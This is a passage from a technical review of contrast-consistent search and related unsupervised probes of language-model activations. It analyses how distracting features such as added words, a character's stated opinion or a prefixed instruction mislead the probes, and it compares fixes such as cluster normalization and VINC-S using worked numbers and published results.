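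This is the same problem as pooling two templates whose label words have different effects. An experimenter who knew about it could again compute separate averages for the "Banana" pairs and the "Shed" pairs.

Even a small interaction can outweigh truth. The average label gap in this example is five times the truth difference, so the added word only has to change the gap by more than 20 percent in either direction. The effect is largest when the reviews are split evenly between the two words. If a share q of the reviews ends in "Banana", the leftover has a variance of 36q(1 − q), which is less than the variance of 4 due to truth once one of the words appears in fewer than about 13 percent of the reviews. A rare quirk of wording therefore interferes less with PCA than a common one of the same strength.

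Farquhar and colleagues also divided each coordinate of the activations by its standard deviation. This would give the leftover and truth equal variance if each had its own coordinate. Models usually spread a feature over many coordinates, which is probably why the rescaling did not prevent the problem.

### The leftover also satisfies CCS

In the example, each text of a pair has half of the leftover gap, so its value is +1.5 or −1.5. The next table gives the CCS terms for probes with a θ of length one and no offset. It uses the symmetric confidence term from Farquhar and colleagues.

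| What the direction encodes | Question | p(x+) | p(x-) | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word alone | ends in "Banana" | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Added word alone | ends in "Shed" | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Leftover label gap | ends in "Banana" | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Leftover label gap | ends in "Shed" | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Truth | answer is "positive" | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.07 |
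| Truth | answer is "negative" | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.07 |

The leftover satisfies the consistency requirement exactly, just as truth does, and has less than half the loss.

The same numbers may explain why CCS gives different results from different starting points. A probe halfway between the two directions has a loss of about 0.10, which is higher than in either direction. Gradient descent therefore moves a probe to one of the two directions and leaves it there, even if the other has a lower loss. In this example, about 63 percent of random starts end at the added word and the rest at truth.

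On IMDb, however, the seeds that missed the added word also missed the sentiment. Their probes may have followed another leftover, which appears in a general derivation by Laurito and colleagues. The added word can change the strength of the truth signal as well as that of the label word. A probe that followed this leftover would answer "positive" for good reviews ending in "Banana" and bad reviews ending in "Shed", so it would score 50 percent on both sentiment and the added word.

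### A theorem about arbitrary features

The "Banana" probe is an instance of the theorem that, for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe that predicts it has optimal CCS loss. To prove this, let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the others, and let the probe output h for x+ and 1 − h for x-. The two outputs sum to one and one of them is always 0, so both loss terms are zero, and the averaged prediction is h. The theorem shows only that such a probe exists as a mathematical function, not that a linear probe can compute it from a model's activations or that training would find it.

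The probe in the proof has to flip its output when h changes and also when the label word changes. A linear probe can do this only if the activations contain a direction for the combination of the two. Whether the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on which combinations a model represents.

### Do models represent such combinations?

Marks set out to show that they generally do not, but became convinced that they do. The combination is the exclusive or (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present.

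The main experiment used statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", together with negated statements. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, ran them through Llama-2-13B and recorded the layer 14 activation at the final full stop. He then used labels to train probes to detect whether a statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", whether it was true, and the XORs of these features. A linear probe detected the XOR of "Alice" and "not" almost perfectly, even though a model has no obvious need for it.

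In another version, Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and did the same for the non-negated statements using their own average. This is very close to what happens in a contrast pair, since it is mean normalization with "not" in place of the label word. Linear probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still detect its XOR with "Alice". Marks also tried random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and again found a probe that detected the XOR with near-perfect accuracy.

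The baseline for these tests is 75 percent, because a probe that detects whether at least one of two features is present agrees with their XOR in three of the four possible cases. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR did not exceed this baseline. So probes' ability to detect the XOR seems to depend on something the model learned, though this ability may not be universal. A commenter who tried a similar test on a different model, using Amazon reviews, reported at most 75 percent accuracy on the XOR in preliminary results.

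Marks was unsure why a model would represent these combinations. One commenter suggested that a model computes each feature slightly differently depending on which others are present, for instance because they compete for the same attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). The gaps of 13 and 7 are essentially an example of this.

A later toy model offers another possible explanation. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network to compute, for every pair of its 100 on-off inputs, whether both were on. Nearly every neuron contributed to every output, and different weighted sums of the same neurons can produce any other logical function of two inputs, including XOR. Based on Newgas's simplified values for the neurons, reading off XOR takes weights about twice as large in total as reading off one input. XOR therefore became weakly readable as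 a by-product of another computation, although the network learned nothing specifically about XOR.

Such a combination would normally be too weak to mislead an unsupervised probe. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third directions of greatest variance, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onward. Contrast pairs remove much of this protection because, once the separate effects of the added word and the label word are gone, there is much less other variance to outweigh their combination. Marks's probes were trained with labels, so they show only that such combinations exist. The "Banana" experiment shows that one can be stronger than truth.

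On IMDb, removing every interaction with the label word would also remove truth. The two texts of a pair share the same review and the same added word. The label "positive" is true after a good review and false after a bad one, so whether a text is true depends on the sentiment and the label word together. If sentiment and label word affected the activations independently, the contrast pair would cancel the sentiment and the method would not work. Computing separate averages for good and bad reviews would also erase truth, for the same reason as in a dataset where every answer is "Yes".

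More worryingly for the original CCS results, Marks concludes that a CCS probe could score well on a small model that has no general representation of truth. A direction that encodes the XOR of "the review contains 'great'" and "the label word is 'positive'" would classify many reviews correctly, and a small model might have many such directions.

### When the right answer wins

DBpedia was an exception to the "Banana" result. Its template offers two topics as "Choice 1" and "Choice 2", and the label word is the number. With Chinchilla, the direction of greatest variance separated the questions by whether choice 1 was correct, and the direction of second-greatest variance separated them by the added word. PCA and k-means therefore still did well on the topic. Some CCS seeds found the topic and others found the added word, the kind of split the loss calculation above predicts.

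This exception fits the variance explanation. If the truth difference in the example were 4 instead of 2, its variance would be 16, compared with 9 for the leftover, and PCA would find truth. But PCA picks the most variable direction by definition, and nobody could have predicted from the template alone that the probe would find the added word on IMDb but not on DBpedia.

With T5-11B on DBpedia, all the unsupervised methods scored near chance, even though a supervised probe could solve the task. The model's activations did encode the correct answer, but apparently too weakly for the unsupervised methods to find it.

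The added word affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than either of the other models. Its unsupervised probes often found the right answer, although some CCS seeds still separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction training is the reason. The comparison with T5-11B supports this, since T5-FLAN-XXL is a further-trained version of it, but this is only one pair of models.

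### Alice gives her opinion

Real datasets are unlikely to contain anything like "Banana" and "Shed", so the team also tried a more natural template. It introduces Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It follows the review with either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. It then adds the question "What do you think?" and ends with "I think it is" and the label word.

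With Chinchilla on IMDb, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. This time, the CCS results did not split between seeds. Results were mostly the same for the other datasets and models, although T5-FLAN-XXL showed the effect only when Alice stated her opinion more emphatically.

The team varied the number of sentences giving Alice's opinion from zero to seven, adding lines such as "She says it's clearly positive", to test how emphatic the opinion had to be. One sentence was enough to make the probes follow Alice's opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL took several, and the main experiment with that model used five. Instruction training therefore raised the number of sentences needed but didn't remove the problem. In a 2026 test by Canavan and colleagues, a planted feature based on sycophancy also lowered accuracy, by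 more than 10 points for most methods, while one based on punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may be detecting whether two words match, which is a simpler explanation than that they found a representation of what Alice believes. The label word matches Alice's in x+ if she thinks the review is positive, and in x- if she thinks it is negative. A probe for matching words would give exactly the same answers as a probe for Alice's opinion, without needing any representation of Alice.

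The repetition test can't separate these explanations because every added sentence repeats "positive" or "negative". A more informative test would have Alice say she loved or hated the film, without using either word. If the probes still predicted her opinion, simple word matching could not be the reason.

The template also allows a third reading. Everyone copies Alice's answers, so the speaker who ends the text with "I think it is" should presumably copy them too. A probe that detected which text was the more plausible continuation would therefore follow Alice, regardless of the film's quality. The "Banana" experiment is less open to this reading because the added word gives no reason to prefer either label word. Under all three readings, the probe still fails at its intended task of classifying the review.

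### Alice avoids "Company"

In the last of these experiments, the team used DBpedia, which has fourteen topics, and made half of the texts about companies. Each prompt starts with three solved examples. In the standard template, Alice chooses the right topic in all three. In the modified one, she gives a wrong answer in the two examples about companies, with the explanation that she is an anti-capitalist and avoids the word "Company". The modified prompt also includes a statement that she will avoid it again in the next example. The real question comes last, with "1" or "2" as Alice's choice and no stated opinion from her about the text.

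A probe that tracks Alice's opinion classifies texts about the other topics correctly and texts about companies incorrectly. Its accuracy over the whole dataset would be about 50 percent, which wouldn't show which side of the probe meant "true", so the team used only the texts about other topics to decide this for each probe.

With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS seeds produced probes that gave Alice's answer for the company texts but did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly predicted the correct topic. However, a plot of the activations showed four groups, divided by the correct choice and by whether the text was about a company, so a method that looks for two groups could have divided them either way.

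The other models did not show the same effect. With T5-11B, CCS scored about 60 percent on the other topics and much better on companies, whichever template the team used, and they concluded that the probe had mostly learned to recognize companies. With T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high throughout. Its activations still had a secondary grouping into companies and other topics, and the team attributed the high accuracy partly to luck.

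This makes the experiment much weaker evidence than the other two, especially since Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce its result on any of the three models they tried. The drop from the explicit opinion to the implicit one is consistent with word matching, since Alice no longer uses a word that the label can repeat. But the dataset and the task also changed, so the comparison cannot show whether word matching caused the drop.

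The right answer is also debatable. Alice chooses a topic in the final line of the prompt, and when the text is about a company, everything before that line implies that she will choose wrongly. A line in which she picks the wrong topic therefore describes her accurately. A probe that judged the line's truth would label it true, and the scoring would count this as an error.

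## Normalizing within clusters of similar pairs

If an experimenter knows that half the reviews end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", they can compute separate averages for the two groups, which removes the leftover label gap. Real datasets may contain similar quirks that nobody has noticed. In 2024, Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalization, in which an algorithm finds the groups from the activations alone and the experimenter normalizes each group separately.

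### How the method works

The procedure starts by averaging the two activations of each pair:

mᵢ = ½ [r(xᵢ+) + r(xᵢ-)]

The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds regions where many of these averages lie close together and treats each region as a cluster. Unlike k-means, it does not need the number of clusters in advance. Laurito and colleagues required at least five pairs per cluster. HDBSCAN can leave isolated pairs outside every cluster, so an implementation has to drop them or normalize them as a separate group.

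Next comes the normalization, which uses the averages μ and standard deviations σ of the pair's own cluster c:

φ(xᵢ+) = (r(xᵢ+) − μc+) / σc+

φ(xᵢ-) = (r(xᵢ-) − μc-) / σc-

Finally, the experimenter pools the normalized pairs from all clusters and trains a single probe on them, with CCS or with PCA on differences.

Clustering pairs by the average of their two activations, rather than by the individual activations, is meant to keep truth from affecting the clusters. Averaging cancels features with opposite values in the two texts, so if truth is +1 in one and −1 in the other, it averages to 0 whichever text is true. A word added to both texts shifts their activations the same way, so its effect remains in the average.

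The "Banana" example shows both effects. Suppose that adding "Banana" shifts both texts in a pair by +2 on a separate axis, that adding "Shed" shifts them by −2, and that the gap between the label words is again 13 with "Banana" and 7 with "Shed". The table leaves out the rescaling.

| Added word | Review | Pair average, truth axis | Pair average, added-word axis | Label gap after whole-set normalization | Label gap after cluster normalization | Truth difference |
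|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | good | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Banana | bad | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Shed | good | 0 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Shed | bad | 0 | −2 | −3 | 0 | −2 |

The averages form one group at 2 and another at −2. Every label gap is 13 in the first group and 7 in the second, so subtracting each group's own averages removes the gap completely. The variance left over from the label gap falls from 9 to 0, while the variance from truth stays at 4, so PCA now finds truth.

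The subtraction does not remove the added word's effect on the strength of the truth signal, because that effect has opposite signs for good and bad reviews in the same cluster. Laurito and colleagues accept the remaining effect because it at least involves truth, but a probe could still track it if it varied more than truth does.

### Results on Mistral-7B

Laurito and colleagues repeated the added-word experiment on IMDb, replacing "Banana" and "Shed" with random dictionary words. They then repeated the experiment in which Alice states her opinion. They used the last token's activations at layer 24 of Mistral-7B, training the probes on 70 percent of the reviews and testing them on the rest. The table gives accuracies in percent, with each CCS figure averaged over 50 probes.

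| Experiment | Method | Whole-set normalization | Cluster normalization | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Added words | PCA on differences | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA on differences | 68 | 69 | 85 |

With the added words, cluster normalization closes well over half of the gap to the ceiling for both methods. The probes are still less accurate than the model's own answers, which were right for 86 percent of the reviews when the prompt had no added word. Alice's opinion, however, lowered the model's own accuracy to 59 percent, 18 points below CCS with cluster normalization.

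The Alice results are odd because CCS gains 21 points and PCA gains one. Laurito and colleagues attribute the CCS gain to removing Alice's opinion. But they also report that only a few of the Mistral-7B probes followed her opinion under whole-set normalization, so most of the failing probes must have found something else. And if her opinion had been the strongest direction in the differences, removing it should have helped PCA at least as much as CCS.

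A possible explanation is that cluster normalization also changes the pair averages, which affect CCS but not PCA on differences. Suppose a direction scores true texts 1 and false texts −1, but also overlaps with a feature that adds 2 to both scores in half of the pairs and subtracts 2 from both in the rest. In a pair with the +2 shift, the true text scores 3 and the false text scores 1. The probabilities are 0.95 and 0.73, so the consistency term is 0.47. If the two shifts correspond to two clusters, cluster normalization removes them, the scores return to 1 and −1, and the consistency term drops to 0. The difference between the two scores is 2 both before and after cluster normalization, so PCA gives this direction the same variance.

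Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) provide some independent support for this in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. They trained probes with a loss that rewards large differences within pairs and penalizes large pair averages. Across four models and five datasets, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with CCS probes, compared with 0.17 for PCA on differences and 0.78 between different CCS probes. CCS therefore seems to avoid directions along which the pair averages vary a lot, and removing that variation could let it find the truth direction.

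### Five more models, and a result that did not replicate

The team repeated both experiments on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B, reading the layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model, as well as the last layer. Cluster normalization usually beat whole-set normalization in the experiment with added words. It also tended to do better in the experiment with Alice's opinion, but by a smaller margin.

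Phi-2 was an exception in the Alice experiment, where its probes three quarters of the way through the model did worse with cluster normalization. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable. Their results make this doubtful, since Phi-2 answered correctly for 68 percent of the reviews in the Alice prompt, while Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B were at chance.

In the models other than Mistral-7B, Alice's opinion often misled the probes under whole-set normalization, though less than Farquhar and colleagues found. The effect seems real but weaker in general than the Chinchilla results suggested.

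The DBpedia experiment, in which Alice avoids the word "Company", did not replicate. With Mistral-7B, PCA on differences classified every text about a company correctly, even when the prompt described Alice's habit. Most CCS probes were also accurate. A few were near chance, but none came close to the zero percent accuracy on company texts that a probe following Alice would have. Because no probe made the error that normalization was supposed to fix, the experiment could not compare the two normalizations.

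Laurito and colleagues think model size is the most likely reason, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B. This fits the 2023 results for the two T5 models, which have 11 billion parameters and did not show the effect either. However, Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's habit lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers to the company questions from 96 to 39 percent in Mistral-7B and from 97 to 17 percent in Llama-3-8B. These models clearly picked up the habit, so size could at most explain why it did not become a dominant direction in the differences.

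### When the clusters follow the correct answer

The average of a pair may still encode the correct answer to the question, even though averaging cancels the truth value of each text. On IMDb, both texts contain the same review, so their average should still encode the review's sentiment, which is the answer the probe is supposed to find.

In principle, the clustering could separate good reviews from bad ones. All pairs in a cluster would then have the same answer, and subtracting the cluster's averages would remove the variance due to truth, as it does in a dataset where every answer is "Yes". A partial split would reduce this variance. For example, if 90 percent of the reviews in one cluster were good and 10 percent in the other, it would fall from 4 to 1.44.

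Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the pair average contains no information related to knowledge. They write that this seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation.

The risk is probably not limited to sentiment. Schouten and Bloem examined statements about the locations of cities, and their negations, in Llama-2-7b. They found one direction for whether the statement itself was true and a separate one for whether the statement without its "not" was true. A sentence and its negation have the same value on the second direction, so their average keeps that value, which reveals the correct answer.

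Counting the good and bad reviews in each cluster would be an easy direct test on a labelled dataset. Laurito and colleagues report neither these counts nor the number of clusters HDBSCAN found, so the evidence is only indirect.

Most of the results suggest that the clusters did not separate good reviews from bad ones cleanly. If they had, accuracy on Mistral-7B should have stayed near chance instead of rising to 77 and 81 percent. However, the added words could have prevented HDBSCAN from grouping the pairs by sentiment by giving it a more obvious way to group them. The unmodified prompts are more informative because they have no added feature, so sentiment is more likely to determine the clusters. Cluster normalization still tended to do slightly better than whole-set normalization on those prompts. On general true-or-false claims, it changed accuracy by at most a point. Phi-2's lower accuracy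 is consistent with a split on sentiment, but it could have other causes.

Even a clean split might do less harm than the calculation implies, because real truth signals vary in strength. Suppose the truth difference is 3 for emphatic good reviews and 1 for lukewarm ones. In a cluster of only good reviews the average is 2, so the normalized differences are 1 and −1. They no longer indicate the right answer, but they still vary along the truth axis, and PCA can find that axis if nothing else varies more. This might be why training only on incorrect maths solutions did no harm in the 2026 experiments by Canavan and colleagues, although it cannot explain why training only on correct solutions was harmful.

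### Why the test data get whole-set normalization

Laurito and colleagues used cluster normalization only for training. At test time they subtracted the averages of the whole test set, as Burns and colleagues had done. They did this because they wanted a probe that also works on other datasets, whose pairs may not belong to any training cluster. It also made their results comparable with earlier ones.

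Normalizing over the whole test set also keeps the threshold in the right place when the answers are balanced. Normalizing within clusters that followed the correct answer would move the good and bad reviews to the same position, and even a perfect direction could not tell them apart.

However, the leftover label gap is still present in the test data. It doesn't affect a probe that points exactly along the truth axis, but it does affect one that is slightly off. In the "Banana" example, with the same noise as before, suppose a probe is tilted 30 degrees from truth towards the leftover. The truth difference contributes 1.73 to its score and the leftover contributes 1.5. For half of the reviews, the two contributions have the same sign and the probe gets nearly every answer right. For the other half, they have opposite signs, which leaves a margin of only 0.23, and the probe gets 59 percent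 right. Its overall accuracy is 80 percent, compared with 96 percent without the leftover. Imperfect directions could therefore account for much of the remaining distance to the ceiling.

Rescaling adds a further mismatch. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster but 5 over the whole dataset, because the clusters lie far apart on it. Training divides it by 1 and testing divides it by 5, so its weight in θ has a fifth of the effect at test time. If other coordinates shrink by different factors, the probe effectively points in a different direction from the one it learned.

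### A later test, and other ways to handle unwanted features

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalization on arithmetic problems with Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of two proposed solutions at random. Cluster normalization did not appreciably improve on whole-set normalization for either CCS or PCA. They did not run it on their other datasets.

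The difference between the two kinds of distraction may explain this. The two added words split the reviews into two obvious groups. The professor gives a different number in nearly every problem, and the probe is misled by whether that number agrees with the first or second solution. Pairs where it agrees with the same solution may have little else in common, so their averages may not be close together. If no cluster corresponds to the unwanted feature, normalizing within clusters cannot remove it.

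Schouten and Bloem's method looks for every direction that reliably flips within pairs and ranks them by strength, whereas cluster normalization is meant to remove unwanted differences between the two texts before training. One direction much stronger than the rest suggests that the pairs isolate a single feature. If several are strong, the pairs may differ in more than one feature, and someone has to examine the directions to find out which, if any, represents truth.

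A third approach is to write each question in several ways. EleutherAI's successor to CCS, called VINC-S, builds on the idea that rewording a statement should not change whether it is true. The team worked on it in 2023 and published the results in May 2024. For each direction, it computes

a × confidence + b × consistency − c × paraphrase variance + d × supervision

and picks the direction of length one with the highest total. The confidence and consistency parts are those of PCA on differences, applied to the average activation of each set of paraphrases. Paraphrase variance measures how much the scores differ within a set. The supervision part is optional and rewards directions that separate labelled true statements from labelled false ones. The experimenter chooses the weights a, b, c and d.

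In the "Banana" example, suppose each review has two paraphrases, one with each added word. Along the leftover's direction, x+ is 1.5 with "Banana" and −1.5 with "Shed". These average to zero, so confidence and consistency are both zero, while the paraphrase variance is 2.25 for each text of the pair, or 4.5 in total. The leftover therefore scores −4.5c. Truth has the same value in both paraphrases, so it scores higher, at 2a + 2b.

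But if all paraphrases of a review keep the same added word, the leftover scores 4.5a + 4.5b, which is higher than truth. The experimenter therefore has to vary the distracting feature deliberately, which requires knowing or guessing what it is. Cluster normalization does not require that knowledge. However, VINC-S cannot erase truth by grouping questions with the same answer. Although all paraphrases of a question share one correct answer, the method only penalizes variation within each set and does not subtract the set's average.

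EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the benchmark from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), whose models are fine-tuned to answer truthfully when "Alice" is in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" is. The team trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on harder ones with "Bob". Averaged over all layers, the best VINC-S weightings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for PCA on differences and 0.63 for the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, which requires labels.

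The team concluded that paraphrase invariance might be slightly useful and called the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful. They did not test VINC-S against deliberately added words, where the calculation above suggests it would help most. A version of VINC-S without the supervision part is nevertheless the default in the software package that *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes. The package does not offer cluster normalization, but its developers submitted the package for review in December 2023, before the cluster normalization paper came out.

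## Putting an instruction before the question

An added word or opinion varies from one question to the next, so a probe can mistake it for the answer. An instruction at the start of the prompt is identical for every question and ought to be harmless. If it merely shifted every activation by the same vector v, it would shift the group averages by v too, and mean normalization would remove it:

[r(x) + v] − [μ + v] = r(x) − μ

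An ordinary instruction before the question can raise a probe's accuracy by more than ten points. If the instruction only shifted every question's representation by the same amount, normalization would remove the shift and the probe would receive the same data as without the instruction. The instruction must therefore also change how the model represents the individual questions.

### Three templates for the same questions

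Farquhar and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA. Each question in that dataset comes with both true and false answers, and the team inserted one of them at random. They compared three templates:

- The plain template gives the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and ends with the label word "True" or "False".
- The literal template adds an instruction at the start. It asks for a literal reading of each question and careful research free of common myths, and for the reply "I have no comment" in case of any doubt.
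- The professor template adds the same instruction but presents it as one that a Professor Smith received, and introduces what follows as the professor's responses.

The instruction comes word for word from the 2021 paper that introduced TruthfulQA, where it had improved the answers models wrote. Farquhar and colleagues kept the wording to test a prompt people might use, not one designed to make the probes fail.

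With Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes did poorly on the plain template and better on the other two. PCA on differences and k-means improved the most. In plots of the activations, true and false answers were somewhat easier to tell apart under the other two templates than under the plain one, where they formed no visible groups.

The T5 models showed less of a pattern. T5-11B mostly stayed at chance regardless of the template. With T5-FLAN-XXL, k-means on the professor template did clearly better than the other combinations of method and template, but the differences between templates otherwise followed no consistent pattern.

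Identifying the best of the three templates required labels. Someone with unlabelled questions could reasonably have chosen any of them, and the CCS loss is little help in choosing. In the "Banana" example, classifying by the added word gave a lower loss than classifying by truth, so picking the template with the lowest loss could favour one with a strong distraction.

### The same comparison on CommonClaim

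Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B. They read through TruthfulQA first and found so many ambiguous questions that they switched to CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the last row is the accuracy of the model's own answers.

| Method | Plain | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
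| PCA on differences | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS, average of 50 probes | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Supervised ceiling | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Model's own answers | 72 | 71 | 65 |

The instruction raised PCA from 15 points below the ceiling to 2 points below it. CCS improved less, and its probes varied slightly more in accuracy under the plain template than under the other two. Cluster normalization made no real difference. Every prompt in a run contains the same instruction, so there are no groups with and without it to normalize separately.

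Laurito and colleagues also ran the three templates on TruthfulQA, but accuracy varied so much between probes that they drew no conclusion. The CommonClaim figures therefore support the Chinchilla result but do not replicate it on the same questions.

### Why the ceiling can stay the same

The constant ceiling means that a probe trained with labels could read truth equally well under all three templates. The instruction only made truth more salient, so methods that search for large variation were more likely to find it.

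One of these properties can change without the other because they depend on different quantities. A supervised probe's accuracy depends on the size of the truth signal relative to the noise along the same axis. PCA's result depends on the total variance along that axis, signal plus noise, relative to the variance along other axes. Suppose truth contributes +2 or −2 to the difference between x+ and x-, and the noise along the truth axis has a standard deviation of 2.28. A probe that points exactly along that axis gets 81 percent right. The next table adds a competing feature, unrelated to the answer, and shows two ways an instruction could help.

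| Template | Truth difference | Noise along the truth axis | Variance along the truth axis | Variance of the competing feature | Supervised accuracy | PCA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | ±2 | 2.28 | 9.2 | 12 | 81% | 50% |
| Instruction stretches the truth axis | ±3 | 3.42 | 20.7 | 12 | 81% | 81% |
| Instruction weakens the competing feature | ±2 | 2.28 | 9.2 | 6 | 81% | 81% |

In both cases the ratio of truth to noise and the ceiling stay the same, while PCA switches from the competing feature to truth. Mistral's 66 percent under the plain template is above chance, so the direction PCA found there must have been partly correlated with truth. A feature such as how familiar a claim sounds would produce that figure if it matched the right answer on about two thirds of the questions.

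Some evidence suggests that added text can lengthen the truth axis. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) took the difference between a model's activations just before it gave a true answer about a statement and just before it gave a false one. They then measured how adding context, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis, changed the length of this difference. The length usually grew in the middle layers of four models. In the last layer, it grew on seven of eight datasets for Llama-3.1-8B, but results for the other three models were mixed. Relevant context generally changed the length or direction of the difference more than irrelevant context did.

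This is only indirect support, because a fact-check supplies evidence about the claim and an instruction to avoid myths supplies none. Adarsh and colleagues also did not compare the growth with changes along other directions, and only a relative change would affect PCA.

### Spread across templates in the 2022 experiments

These results seem to conflict with one of the original claims for CCS. Burns and colleagues reported that CCS was only about half as sensitive to the choice of template as the model's own answers. They used 8 to 13 templates per dataset. For each model and dataset, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across templates, then averaged the results over the datasets. The table gives these averages in percentage points, again excluding T0 from the mean.

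| Method | Spread across templates |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 6.1 |
| PCA on differences | 4.1 |
| CCS | 3.2 |
| Supervised ceiling | 2.4 |

The difference was largest for UnifiedQA, where the spread was 2.7 points for CCS and 7.1 for calibrated zero-shot. T0 was an exception, since its own answers varied slightly less than the CCS probe's. The ceiling also varies across templates, so some of the variation probably comes from templates that make truth harder to read with any method.

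However, Burns and colleagues trained one probe on all of a dataset's templates, then measured its accuracy on each template and reported the average. The figure of 3.2 therefore measures how evenly a single direction works across templates. It does not show how much the result would have changed if they had trained on only one template, as Farquhar and colleagues and Laurito and colleagues did.

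The two can differ greatly. Suppose there are nine templates, and truth has a variance of 9.2 under each, as in the previous example, while a competing feature has a variance of 12 under some templates and 1 under the rest. Because each template has its own averages, a feature's variance in the pooled data is the mean of its variances under the individual templates.

| Templates where the competing feature is strong | Nine separate PCA probes | Spread | Pooled variance of the competing feature | One pooled PCA probe | Spread |
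|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | three at 81%, six at 50% | 14.6 | 8.3 | 81% on every template | 0 |
| 7 of 9 | two at 81%, seven at 50% | 12.9 | 9.6 | 50% on every template | 0 |

Pooling removes the spread in both cases, but in the second it makes the probe equally bad everywhere. A small spread therefore suggests that the probe is consistent, but not that it has found truth. Pooling works best when each template has its own distracting feature. For example, a feature with a variance of 12 under one template and 0 under the other eight would have an average variance of only 1.3 in the pooled data.

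Probes trained separately on Mistral-7B did not reproduce the advantage over the model's own answers. Across the three CommonClaim templates, the standard deviation of accuracy is 4.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for PCA on differences, compared with 3.1 for the model's own answers. Three templates on one model are too few to establish a general rule, and these three differ more from one another than the 2022 templates, which mostly reworded the question.

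### One template or several

If pooling averages out distractions, training on several templates should improve accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues checked this to justify using only one, and found no major effect:

- On BoolQ, a single template was slightly worse for Chinchilla and T5-11B, and made no difference for T5-FLAN-XXL.
- On IMDb with Chinchilla, a single template was slightly better, and the results varied less between seeds.
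- On DBpedia with T5-11B, a single template was again slightly better.
- The remaining combinations came out about the same.

So the standard templates for these datasets probably do not each introduce their own strong distraction. The comparison did not pool templates with and without an instruction, so it provides little evidence about TruthfulQA, where the plain template did much worse than the other two.

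Burns and colleagues also trained CCS on one template and tested it on all the others in the same dataset. CCS often did well, so a direction learned from one wording can work for another. But they chose the template on which the model's own answers were most accurate, and finding that template requires labels.

### Should a probe for knowledge ignore the instruction?

Farquhar and colleagues describe the instruction as irrelevant. A request to read the question literally doesn't change whether an answer is true, so in their view a probe that detected knowledge would do equally well with and without it. In an earlier test by Burns and colleagues, CCS came close to this. Putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This is weaker evidence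 than it appears, because the prefix had little effect on most of the other models. A prefix of correctly answered questions also had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

The opposing view is that an instruction can change what the model evaluates. Suppose the question is what happens if you break a mirror, and the answer is that you get seven years of bad luck. That answer correctly describes the superstition but is literally false. An instruction to read the question literally makes clear that the label "True" refers to the literal claim, which is the only reading the dataset scores. Burns and colleagues wrote that CCS requires the model to be able to evaluate whether the input is true and to actually do so while reading it. A question without an instruction might not always prompt that evaluation.

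A supervised probe for literal truth scored 81 percent both with the instruction and under the plain template, which is evidence against both versions of this argument. If Mistral-7B had evaluated the superstition instead of the literal claim, or evaluated nothing, the probe should have done worse under the plain template. At most, the instruction changed which of several readings was more prominent.

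Laurito and colleagues suggest a different explanation. A model that reads about a careful professor may simulate someone who knows more, in which case the probe would pick up simulated knowledge. Their results give this limited support. PCA gained just as much from the literal template, which mentions no professor, as from the professor template, and CCS came within three points. The professor template also did not reliably improve the models' own answers. Accuracy rose from 69 to 72 percent in Llama-3-8B, fell in Mistral-7B, and stayed at 54 percent in Phi-2.

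A direct test would look at the errors of the plain-template probe. If it labelled popular misconceptions as true more often than other false claims, it would be tracking what people commonly say, and the instruction would have shifted it to tracking facts. If its errors were spread evenly, the competing feature would be something else. The experiments also lack a control with an equally long but pointless introduction, so we can't tell whether the meaning of the instruction caused the gain.

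### Context that should matter and context that should not

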